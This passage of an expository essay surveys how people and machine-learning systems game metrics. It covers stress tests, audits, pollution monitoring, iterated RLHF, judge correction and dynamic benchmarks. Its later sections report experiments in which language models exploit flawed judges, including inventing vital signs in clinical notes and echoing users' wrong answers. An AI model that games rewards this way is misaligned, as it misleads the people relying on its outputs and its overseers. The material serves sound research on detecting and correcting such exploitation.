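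Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended this secrecy in 2016. Leitner and Williams quote his warning that banks would "optimize portfolio characteristics based on the parameters of the model" and take risks that the model measured badly. Suppose one type of loan would lose 8% in a crisis but the model projects 5%, while another would lose 7% and the model projects 7%. A bank that moves $100 million from the second type to the first lowers its projected losses by $2 million but raises its real losses by $1 million.

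If the Fed publishes the model, every bank can find the same mistake in it. They may all buy the loans whose risk it understates, and a crisis that hits those loans would hurt all of them at once. Leitner and Williams suggest that even the hypothetical portfolios could have this effect, because banks might copy portfolios whose results they could predict. Banks might also put less work into their own risk models.

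Banks complained that careful preparation could still end in an unexpected and expensive failure. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec points out that nobody outside the regulator can check a confidential model's accuracy. Using data from the 2008 crisis, he argues that inaccurate models and secrecy could lead to costly misallocation of banks' resources.

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise its stress test. Industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued the Fed that same month, demanding more transparency and a say in how it makes the rules. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

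The 2025 proposal went much further than the 2019 changes. With it, the Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models, along with their limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It also proposed to publish this documentation every year, invite comments on each year's scenarios, and answer substantive comments on any major model change before making it. The Fed expected these steps to increase confidence in the test's fairness, improve the models through outside criticism, help banks plan, and let investors judge banks' risks better.

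The proposal keeps some protection against gaming that does not depend on secret models. Under the old calendar, the test used banks' balance sheets from December 31, and the Fed had until mid-February to announce the scenarios, so a bank could not rearrange the loans being tested after seeing the scenarios. The proposal moves the balance sheet date to September 30 to leave time for comments. For trading portfolios, the date varies from year to year, and the Fed proposed to choose it from a wider window.

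In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first correct its models in response to comments (Mondo Visione, *Federal Reserve Board finalizes hypothetical scenarios for its annual stress test*, 2026). *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' combined capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any test since 2020. This is not good evidence of gaming, because the result could not change any bank's buffer and the scenario and models can change from year to year.

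The Fed finalized its stress test reforms on September 30, 2026, by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account. From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's two most recent results if the bank took part in both years. It expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading portfolios will face two different market shocks, and only the larger loss will count.

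Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the reforms, warning that they would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. That would also reduce the incentive to game it. It is not yet clear whether banks will converge on assets whose risk the models underestimate, since no buffer based on the published models has taken effect.

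### Predictable school tests

Keeping a test's topics secret gives teachers a reason to cover the whole curriculum, but it can also discourage pupils from studying. Suppose a test covers two of ten topics. If the topics are secret, each has a 20% chance of appearing, so a pupil who will study any topic with at least a 10% chance studies all ten, while a pupil who needs a 30% chance studies none. If the school announces the two topics, both pupils study those two. According to Leitner and Williams, Edward Lazear reached a similar conclusion in 2006, that announcing what will be monitored can be better when people respond weakly to penalties.

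Teachers can often predict a test's topics from earlier tests, even when the questions are secret. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, studied results on individual questions from mathematics and English tests in three American states. The states had long lists of standards for pupils to meet, but a few standards typically accounted for a large share of the points, and the tests consistently left others out.

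Pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of earlier tests. Jennings and Bearak take this as a sign that teachers concentrated on predictable topics. If so, the scores overstated how well pupils had learned the whole curriculum. The comparison can't prove that teachers chose these standards because they were predictable. Teachers may have spent more time on them for good educational reasons, and test writers may have favoured them for the same reasons.

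### Published rules that expect manipulation

A third option is to publish the rule but design it on the assumption that people will try to game it. Some lenders in developing countries use phone data to decide who gets a loan, and some aid programmes use it to find poor households. People who learn the rule can change how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) presents a method that accounts for these changes and tests it in Kenya.

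A simplified version shows the principle. Suppose a rule gives weight w to the number of calls a person makes, and faking m extra calls costs that person cm²/2. The benefit of faking is wm, so the best choice is m = w/c. If c is the same for everyone, all the counts rise equally and the lender can subtract the increase. If c varies, people who find faking cheap gain an advantage. The resulting distortion has variance

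w² × Var(1/c)

so doubling the weight quadruples it. The lender should therefore give less weight to behaviour that some people can fake much more easily than others, even if it predicts income well in data from before anyone knew the rule.

In the experiment, participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers first paid them to change individual behaviours, to learn how hard each was to manipulate. They then offered participants a reward if a rule classified them in a certain way, for example as having a high income. Rules designed to withstand manipulation classified participants more accurately than ordinary machine learning rules did when participants knew the rule being used.

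This approach avoids the need for secrecy, but it is less accurate than the ordinary rule when nobody manipulates their data, because the ordinary rule uses all the information in every behaviour. The method also depends on estimates of how hard each behaviour is to fake, which may become outdated if somebody writes an app that fakes one automatically. The experiment's rewards were small payments, and people might try harder to get a large loan.

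### How secrets leak and what they cost

If a secret score is a weighted sum of 20 known quantities, anyone with 20 sufficiently different results can calculate all the weights exactly. Noise and changes to the rule slow this down but don't stop it if the rule stays roughly the same. Participants can also pool their results. The Fed publishes the projected losses and revenues of every bank it tests, so a consultant could compare many banks at once. Employees who know the rule may also take jobs at the firms it governs.

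Secret rules rarely leak to everyone equally. A large bank can pay specialists to reconstruct the regulator's model, while a small one may have to guess. Secrecy then protects the rule mainly from people who can't afford to work it out, and the regulator may not notice that the rule has leaked.

Computer security experts have long warned against depending on secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, cite Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle for military codes, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy obtains its design. They accept that hiding a well-designed system can make it somewhat harder to attack. But secrecy doesn't remove a design's flaws, and it makes a friendly outsider less likely to find them before an attacker does.

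The analogy with codes is imperfect. A published code can still rely on a secret key, which its users can easily replace, but a published stress test has no such key. Every model of bank losses also has errors that a bank could exploit, so publishing the test helps only if outsiders find errors and the regulator corrects them before banks can profit.

Secrecy also makes decisions harder to challenge. Someone who is refused a loan under a secret rule can't tell whether the lender used wrong data, gave weight to something irrelevant, or applied the rule correctly. Manheim notes that the law may require transparency. Hall and colleagues consider public trust especially important for systems that people can't realistically avoid, such as banking and automated decisions about their lives.

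## Random metrics and random inspections

A regulator can publish a rule in full and still leave people uncertain about what it will check. A tax office, for example, can explain how it audits a return and then pick the returns to audit at random. This differs from secrecy because only the draw is unknown. People can still challenge the rule, and knowing the last draw doesn't help them predict the next one.

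For someone who cares only about the average outcome, cheating pays if

gain > probability of inspection × penalty

Suppose an official can take $500 from a building project. If the chance of an inspection is 4%, the penalty has to be above $12,500 to deter the theft. If the chance is 25%, a penalty above $2,000 is enough. But if inspectors can prove only one theft in ten, both figures are ten times as high.

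### Announcing the checks or leaving them to chance

Random checks spread a limited number of inspections over many cases, so the chance of being inspected in any one case may be too low to deter anyone. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding drivers to explain when it is better to announce what will be checked.

Suppose the fine for speeding is $100 and the police can watch 20% of a town's roads. Some drivers gain $10 from speeding on a road and others gain $40. If the police choose the roads at random, the expected fine is $20 everywhere, which deters only the drivers who gain $10. If they announce which roads they are watching, both groups slow down there and speed everywhere else.

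The police can also combine the two methods by announcing a zone that contains 40% of the roads and watching a random half of those roads. The expected fine inside the zone is $50, enough to deter both groups. The table shows the share of roads on which each group obeys the limit.

| Policy | Drivers who gain $10 | Drivers who gain $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks on all roads | 100% | 0% |
| Exact locations announced | 20% | 20% |
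| Zone announced, random checks inside it | 40% | 40% |

The zone is better than random checks everywhere unless more than 40% of drivers belong to the first group. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows more generally that the best strategy for minimizing crime can include irregular periods of intense policing.

Lazear applies the same reasoning to schools, with the effort of learning in place of the gain from speeding, and concludes that schools should tell pupils who find learning difficult exactly what a test requires. The best policy also depends on the cost of monitoring. If the police could afford to watch half the roads, random checks would deter both groups of drivers everywhere.

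### How much inspection deters

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested a large increase in inspection in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical village received about $8,800. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

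To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate the quantity of materials. He used other surveys to establish local prices and wages, and built four short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost without theft. The difference between what a village reported spending and what the road should have cost was 27.7% in villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in villages that were certain to be audited. The effect was just as large in villages that auditors had not yet visited when the engineers took their measurements, so the threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce theft.

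Almost a fifth of the money still went missing even when an audit was certain, probably because punishment remained unlikely. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, that could not support a prosecution. The main risks for officials were public embarrassment and losing an election. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years.

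The experiment compares a guaranteed audit with a small random chance of one, so it shows the effect of more inspection, not of unpredictability. Olken suspected that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the reduction at a lower cost.

*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2011) reports an experiment in Brazil on whether a higher risk of audit reduces corruption. Since 2003, the federal government has used a public lottery to choose municipalities for audits of how they spend federal money. In May 2009 it told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk from about 5% to 25%. The share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption was about 15 percentage points lower in this group than in municipalities at the usual risk.

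The same increase in risk had no measurable effect on the quality of local health care, although patients often reported absent doctors or closed clinics. Zamboni and Litschig point to differences in the penalties and in how easily wrongdoing can be proved. Officials who rig a purchase can face fines and prison, and the paperwork provides evidence. Health workers can at most lose their jobs, and an auditor can rarely prove that a clinic was closed on a particular day, so inspecting them more often may add little to the penalty they expect.

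People also respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the true one. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) used later rounds of the Brazilian lottery to compare municipalities that had been audited before with others on their first audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, although both groups had faced the same chance of being drawn. An audit of a neighbouring municipality also reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with local media. Avis and colleagues think that mayors, who do not know how many lotteries the government will hold, learn about the risk from these audits. In their model, most of the reduction comes from mayors expecting greater legal consequences.

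### A schedule that polluters can predict

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows many air pollution monitors to run only one day in six. The agency publishes a calendar of monitoring days for the coming year because a random schedule would have been harder to administer. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

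Near 1,193 monitoring sites, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Sites with daily monitoring showed no such cycle. When a monitor closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to other days.

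The gap was much larger than average, at over 7%, when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since they were 10% more likely on monitoring days to begin public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy.

With a published calendar, lowering emissions for one day improves one reading. If the EPA drew one day in six at random and kept the date hidden until it was over, a county would have to lower emissions on six days, on average, to improve one reading, and the air would be cleaner on all six. Gaming the monitor would then cost about as much as complying. Zou did not test a random schedule but found that monitoring every third day reduced the gap to less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. Daily monitoring closes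 the gap but costs about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six.

A random schedule would work only if the people running the monitors could not learn the date early or skip a reading. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found signs of strategic shutdowns in clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

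### Whether misconduct moves elsewhere

An inspection can only deter what the inspector checks. Olken's auditors examined accounts and construction work but not who got the jobs. In villages certain to be audited, relatives of local government officials became 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. On average, 30% of households had such work. Officials may have replaced theft with favours for their families, or hired relatives because they trusted them to work well. Olken considers the first explanation more likely, partly because workers with many other social ties did not benefit in the same way, but calls the evidence suggestive.

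In Brazil, unaudited behaviour moved in the opposite direction. *Audits and Government Hiring Practices* (Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier, 2020) studied jobs that mayors could fill without a competitive examination, which the audits did not directly cover. Municipalities audited between 2003 and 2004 later had about 12% fewer of these employees per resident than other municipalities, with no measurable decline in public services. Audited mayors may have become more careful in general, while the Indonesian officials knew about an audit of one particular project. Zamboni and Litschig, however, could not rule out that corruption had moved to money from other sources or to later years.

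A predictable checklist can cause distortions. In Chile, auditors made more than twice as many checks on purchases by auction as on comparable contracts awarded directly. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that public bodies held fewer auctions after an audit, although auctions are the more transparent method. To prevent this, the auditors would have had to vary what they checked, or at least check both kinds of purchase equally. Using a lottery to choose which public bodies to audit would not have prevented it.

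### Random weights and random tests

In machine learning, a developer can randomize the reward itself, for example by scoring each output with one of several metrics or by changing their weights at every training step. If the draw doesn't depend on the output, the expected score from two metrics m₁ and m₂ with random weights w₁ and w₂ is

E[w₁]m₁ + E[w₂]m₂

This is a weighted average with fixed weights, so an optimizer that maximizes the expected score will choose the same output as it would if the developer averaged the metrics. In the table, each metric has a 50% chance of being used.

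| Answer | True quality | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploits metric 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Exploits an error in both metrics | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The second answer would win under metric 1 alone, but randomizing between the metrics prevents this. The third answer still wins because both metrics share the error. Randomizing takes less computation than averaging because the developer computes only one metric per output.

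People may respond more strongly than this calculation implies. A school that might face any of 50 tests has limited time to prepare tricks for each, so ordinary teaching may become the easier option. But a training algorithm can adapt to all 50 at once if it runs for long enough.

When people can't agree on a metric, Manheim suggests choosing one by lot, which avoids an incoherent compromise. Evaluators can also randomly assign different metrics to different groups and compare the results. But randomly chosen weights fit the goal less well than carefully chosen ones.

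Random subsets of a test work similarly. A developer with 10,000 questions might draw 500 for each evaluation, so memorizing a few questions helps little. A model trained on the whole collection will still do well on every draw. The smaller test is also less precise, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points for a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly.

The rubric experiments by Yang and colleagues come closest to a direct test of random rewards. In them, dropping criteria at random slowed the decline of the gold score. If all criteria have equal weight, a random subset gives the same score on average as the full rubric. The benefit therefore probably came from how training responded to the changing scores. A trick that satisfies only a few criteria earns an unreliable reward, so the model may learn it more slowly.

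### Random tests when errors are extreme

Random draws may help much less if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but still likely enough to matter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that for some errors of this kind, even a proxy that has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal can become harmful when used to select fewer than the top 14% of candidates. Their theorems cover only a single fixed measure, so they don't establish how well randomly drawn tests would work.

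A simple case gives some idea. Suppose there are five tests with independent errors, and the probability that one test overrates a candidate by more than x is 1/x³ for large x. An optimizer facing random draws maximizes the average of the five. That average is too high by more than x mainly when one test is wrong by more than 5x, which has a probability of about

5 × 1/(5x)³ = 1/(25x³)

Such errors are 25 times rarer than with one test, so searching 2,500 candidates finds about as many of them as searching 100 did before. With normally distributed errors, five independent judges allowed a search through ten billion candidates under the same bound. When errors are heavy-tailed, averaging or randomizing still delays divergence, but by a far smaller factor.

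El-Mhamdi and Hoang also warn that tests on fixed data miss the changes an algorithm causes once people use it, such as users becoming addicted to a recommendation system. Random subsets of the same data would miss those changes too.

### Random human review

Randomization is most useful when a trustworthy check exists but costs too much to apply to every output. Suppose a developer scores all outputs with a cheap proxy and sends a random share p to human experts. For the reviewed outputs, the developer replaces the reward with

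proxy score + (human score − proxy score)/p

The correction applies with probability p, so the expected reward is exactly the human score. This removes even errors that all the automatic metrics share, unless the experts share them too.

Random review makes the correction noisy. If the proxy overrates an output by 3 points and the review probability p is 2%, a review subtracts 3/0.02 = 150 points, while the 98% of such outputs that go unreviewed lose nothing. The correction has a standard deviation of 21 points, seven times the error it is meant to fix, so a training algorithm needs many similar outputs to learn from it.

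Large penalties therefore work differently on people and on models in training. The Indonesian officials stole less before any auditor arrived because they knew an audit was coming. A standard training algorithm responds only to rewards it has already received. If an exploit appears in one of every 10,000 outputs and experts review 2% of all outputs, a reviewer will see the exploit about once in 500,000 outputs, and until then training will keep reinforcing it.

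## Retraining the proxy and rebuilding the test: theory and experiments

When a reviewer finds an exploit, the developer can also use it to repair the proxy. The developer can repeat this process by optimizing the proxy, finding outputs whose proxy scores don't match the true goal, labeling them correctly, refitting the proxy and optimizing again. A developer who works this way expects every proxy to fail eventually and tries to replace each one before its failure does much harm.

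### Updating an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that leave out part of the goal. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true goal is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

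Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1 and the other two at 7. The system raises the first pair equally by lowering the second pair equally.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually does this kind of damage. Changing the world far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. If that attribute can fall without limit, so can the true value.

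Designers who can update the proxy may avoid this. They calculate each attribute's sensitivity, which is the true value of a small increase divided by the amount of the shared resource it uses. In the example, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s), so revenue and engagement start with sensitivities of 0.5 and the other two with about 0.07. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, raising it also raises the true goal, at least near the current state. The designers let the system run for a while, recalculate the sensitivities, and then change the proxy or stop the system.

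The proof needs three conditions:

- The optimizer is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as it must to raise the proxy. A wasteful optimizer could destroy most of the diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the safest plan would be to switch it off at once.
- The designers can tell which attributes matter most in the current state.
- The system changes slowly compared with the time between updates. If revenue and engagement each rise by one unit a week, a review after four weeks comes exactly at the peak, but a review after six weeks finds that the whole gain has gone.

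Even then, updating can stop short of the best state. Suppose three attributes are at 4 and the fourth is at 7.2, for a total of 19.2. A proxy with at most two attributes can't guarantee an improvement from there, because the optimizer might improve the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute that matters just as much. If the optimizer could keep all omitted attributes exactly constant, the designers could repeatedly choose the most and least sensitive attributes as the proxy and reach the maximum of 20. But it is hard to hold many attributes constant when nobody has listed them. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one concern was how well the results apply to real systems.

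### Retraining the reward model in rounds

For language models, the usual form of revision is to collect new preferences on the latest model's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds to see whether overoptimization goes away. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

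In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new proxy with 70 million parameters on these choices and optimized the language model against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was very weak, so the language model could move hundreds of nats from its starting point. The researchers repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

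After the first round, the gold score collapsed to negative values beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances if the language model restarted from its original weights in every round. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and every configuration still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

The results depended on what the researchers carried over from one round to the next:

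| Carried over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | all rounds, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, latest round only | using all the data worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward models | latest only, mean score, minimum score, averaged weights | combining small models had no clear advantage over using the latest one |
| Language model | original weights, latest weights, a mixture of the two | restarting from the original weights was the most robust |

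By the fourth round, a proxy trained on all the data was trained on four times as many comparisons as the first proxy, which probably explains part of its advantage. But proxies trained only on the latest round's data were also much better than the first proxy, with the same number of comparisons. Much of the benefit therefore came from labelling the kinds of answers that optimization had produced.

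With larger proxies of 160 million parameters, taking the mean or minimum score over all rounds came close to the results from pooling the data.

An overoptimized language model was hard to repair, even with a better proxy. When each round continued from the latest weights, the model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to prolonged optimization, which had left the model's answers with too little variety. Mixing the latest weights with earlier ones steadily improved the average score but did not rescue the worst runs. Restarting avoids the problem but discards anything useful the model had learned.

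Repeatedly optimizing against a reward model and retraining it on the results could, in principle, produce a stable reward model, meaning one that another round would leave unchanged. A theorem guarantees rapid convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates this condition, so each time the reward model is repaired, the language model may shift to very different outputs.

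The gold model in this experiment both labelled the answers and evaluated the result, as in Coste and colleagues' study of ensembles. The improvement therefore shows how well retraining works when the labels are always right.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Each round of retraining needs new labels and another training run. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs experts should label if a developer can correct a judge only once before the final training. The obvious choice, a sample of the starting model's outputs, can fail because a judge can be accurate on nearly all of them and still badly overrate a few rare ones, which optimization will then make more common.

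They assume that training reaches the ideal solution for a KL penalty of weight λ, which multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales. Compared with training on the true reward, the developer then loses at most

coverage factor × variance of the corrected judge's error / (2λ)

where the variance is over the distribution from which the developer draws outputs to label. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under a model that training might produce and its probability in that distribution. It is large if training could make an output common that experts would rarely see.

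The worst coverage factor is as small as possible when the labelling sample is drawn from a distribution that Dandapanthula and colleagues call the envelope. It takes the highest probability that any candidate model gives each output and rescales these values to add up to one. Suppose one candidate model produces outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and another with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The highest values are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, which add up to 1.8, so the envelope gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.44, 0.11 and 0.44. Each output is then at most 1.8 times as likely under either model as in the labelling sample.

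No other labelling distribution can do better than the envelope. Under any labelling distribution, each output has a ratio, which is its highest probability divided by its probability of being drawn. The average of these ratios under that distribution is always the sum of the highest probabilities, here 1.8, so the largest ratio is at least 1.8. With the envelope, every ratio equals 1.8.

A developer doesn't know the true reward, so the candidates are all the models that would result from rewards close to the current judge's. In the simplest version, S limits how much a correction can change the difference between two outputs' scores. If the model trained against the uncorrected judge produces an output with probability s, the highest probability that any candidate gives it is

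s / (s + (1 − s) exp(−S/λ))

With S/λ = 3, this raises a probability of 0.1% about twentyfold and leaves a probability of 90% close to its maximum. The envelope therefore resembles the outputs of the badly trained model, with more weight on those that are still rare. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model against the uncorrected judge.
2. Sample its outputs, accepting unlikely ones more often than likely ones.
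3. Have experts label the accepted outputs, and use the labels to correct the judge.
4. Return to the starting model and train it against the corrected judge.

The second step can take many attempts. In one of the researchers' simulations, getting one accepted output would have taken an average of 240,000 attempts, and in another, 13 million. Adding a bonus to a model's reward can instead teach it to sample from the envelope, but so far this has worked only in small artificial settings.

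### One good output and many bad ones

Dandapanthula and colleagues work through a case with one good output and K bad ones. The good output has a true value of 0, and the judge scores it correctly. The bad outputs have a true value of −1, but the judge gives them a positive score. The starting model rarely produces a bad output. Labelling an output corrects the judge's score for that output only.

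Suppose the judge gives a score of 1 to each of 100 bad outputs, and the starting model produces each with a probability of 0.01%, or 1% in total. The judge scores the other 99% of the starting model's outputs correctly. But training with λ = 0.1 multiplies the probability of each bad output by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling, so the trained model produces bad outputs 99.6% of the time.

Correcting most of the errors is not enough. If experts have labelled 99 of the 100 bad outputs, the last one still has a weight of 2.2, compared with 0.99 for the good output, so the trained model produces that bad output 69% of the time.

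Experts who label random outputs from the starting model need about 52,000 labels on average to see all 100 bad outputs. If S is large enough to allow for the judge's errors, the envelope gives all 101 outputs about the same probability, and about 520 labels are enough. Sampling only from the bad outputs would take almost as many labels, because late draws mostly repeat outputs the experts have already seen.

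The model trained against the uncorrected judge also produces all the bad outputs about equally often here, so the developer could label its outputs instead. But the model would favor some bad outputs if the judge overrated them more than others. In a simulation, the judge gave four bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The trained model produced almost only the one scored 8, so labels on its outputs corrected that error and left the other three. With 64 labels, this removed little of the loss, while labels drawn from the envelope removed at least 95%. Ordinary retraining in rounds would probably find the four errors one at a time, with a new training run for each.

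These label counts may be far too high, because corrections in practice can generalize. An expert who marks one invented blood pressure reading as an error can also write a rule against all such readings.

### Trivia answers and clinical notes

In the first of two experiments with language models, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. It could choose only between that answer and the correct one. The judge gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. The researchers calculated the exact effect of training instead of training the model, and tested the result on 58 questions whose answers they had verified.

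In the second, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge scored the notes on completeness, including whether they recorded vital signs, which encouraged the model to invent them. In one transcript, the doctor says only that the vital signs look normal, but a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and a heart rate of 72 got full marks. GPT-5.6 Terra, standing in for physicians, labelled eight notes, and another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's rubric.

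The table gives the trivia results after 256 labels and the clinical results after 64 training updates. Quality is GPT-5.6 Terra's rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the labelled outputs | Wrong trivia answers | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Quality of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Training without labels | 37.7% | 23% (one run) | 0.528 (one run) |
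| Starting model | 33.5% | 15.1% | 0.589 |
| Model trained against the uncorrected judge | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0.680 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.666 |

Labels on the starting model's outputs did little to prevent exploitation. On the clinical task, exploitation got worse with more training. After 128 updates, 19.8% of the notes had at least three invented vital signs, compared with 1.0% when the labels came from the envelope.

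The rubrics based on the starting model's notes included rules against invented findings. But they only reduced or capped the score for invented vital signs, while the rubrics based on the envelope set it to zero. The partial penalty apparently left some reward for inventing them.

Most of the benefit came from labelling outputs of a model that had already exploited the judge. Reweighting those outputs towards the envelope helped somewhat on the trivia task but not on the clinical one, where 17 of the 24 notes each method selected were the same. So far, the envelope has helped most clearly in the simulation where some outputs were overrated more than others. It should also help when the judge underrates good outputs, because training then moves the model away from those outputs, and the model's own outputs no longer reveal the mistake.

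Neither correction produced clinical notes that were clearly better than the untrained model's, since the differences in quality are within the margin of error. The repaired judge mainly kept training from making the notes worse. GPT-5.6 Terra provided both the labels and the final ratings, so the experiment could not detect that model's mistakes.

### Dynamic benchmarks

Tests can go through the same loop. In a dynamic benchmark, people find cases that current models get wrong and add them to the data. Developers then train new models on the larger dataset, and people look for the new models' mistakes. Dynabench, a platform that Douwe Kiela and colleagues presented in 2021, was an early and influential example for language tasks. Its designers wanted to replace fixed tests because models were mastering them without becoming reliable elsewhere.

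*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses how much this design can achieve under generous assumptions. In each round, developers find a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current data. Annotators then identify all the model's errors. The next round's data give equal weight to the original cases and to each earlier model's errors. At the end, the models vote on each case.

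If developers could train perfectly (ε = 0), no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake. At most one of the first three models would then be wrong on any given case, so their majority vote would always be right.

With imperfect training, three rounds still help. The first model's errors make up half the data in the second round. The second model can be wrong on at most ε of the whole, so it repeats at most 2ε of the first model's errors. Since the first model is wrong on at most ε of the original cases, both are wrong on at most 2ε². By the same reasoning, the third model shares errors on at most 3ε² of cases with the first and 6ε² with the second. The majority is wrong only if two models are, so its error is at most

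2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

This assumes that the original data represent the cases people care about. The guaranteed error falls to 0.11% for ε = 1%, but only to 2.75% for ε = 5%.

Further rounds may not reduce the error. Shirali and colleagues prove that the majority's error can remain at ε²/8 or more for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and votes. The models can keep failing on the same small core of cases while their other errors vary. Suppose ε is 10%, each model is wrong on 5% of the original cases, and one in twenty of each model's errors falls in the core, which makes up 0.25% of all cases. The core is only a twentieth of the errors that annotators add, so a new model can get all of it wrong and stay within its 10% limit. Voting doesn't remove errors that the models share, and neither does averaging reward models.

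The theorem describes a possible failure, so Shirali and colleagues ran simulations to see how often something similar happens. They used small models on image recognition (100 runs) and on judging whether one sentence follows from another (50 runs). They removed every case that a reference model had got wrong, so a perfect score was possible. On average, the majority vote still fell short of a perfect score after 20 or more rounds. Final scores were lower when the majority also made the errors that the early models shared, as in the theoretical example.

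Wrong or arbitrary labels cause a different problem, because cases with such labels can accumulate in the data. Suppose 5% of cases have random yes-or-no labels, and a model gets about half of these wrong, plus 1% of all cases for other reasons. Cases with random labels then make up 71% of the errors that annotators report. Once these errors make up half the data, the share of cases with random labels has risen from 5% to 38%. Shirali and colleagues prove that noisy cases can become a substantial part of the data when they are more common than the training error ε. Models trained on such data may neglect the cases that have a right answer, though the theorem does not establish that progress stops sooner.

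A more complex design can lower the error further. The organizers run three rounds, treat the majority vote of the resulting models as a single model, and collect its errors. They then run a second set of three rounds that includes those errors, and later a third set, and combine the results of the three sets by majority vote. With suitable original data, the error is then at most proportional to ε³ instead of ε². This takes nine rounds of model building, and Shirali and colleagues prove that the design can't guarantee an error below ε³/2. They expect more layers to be too complicated in practice.

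### Recognizing errors in new cases

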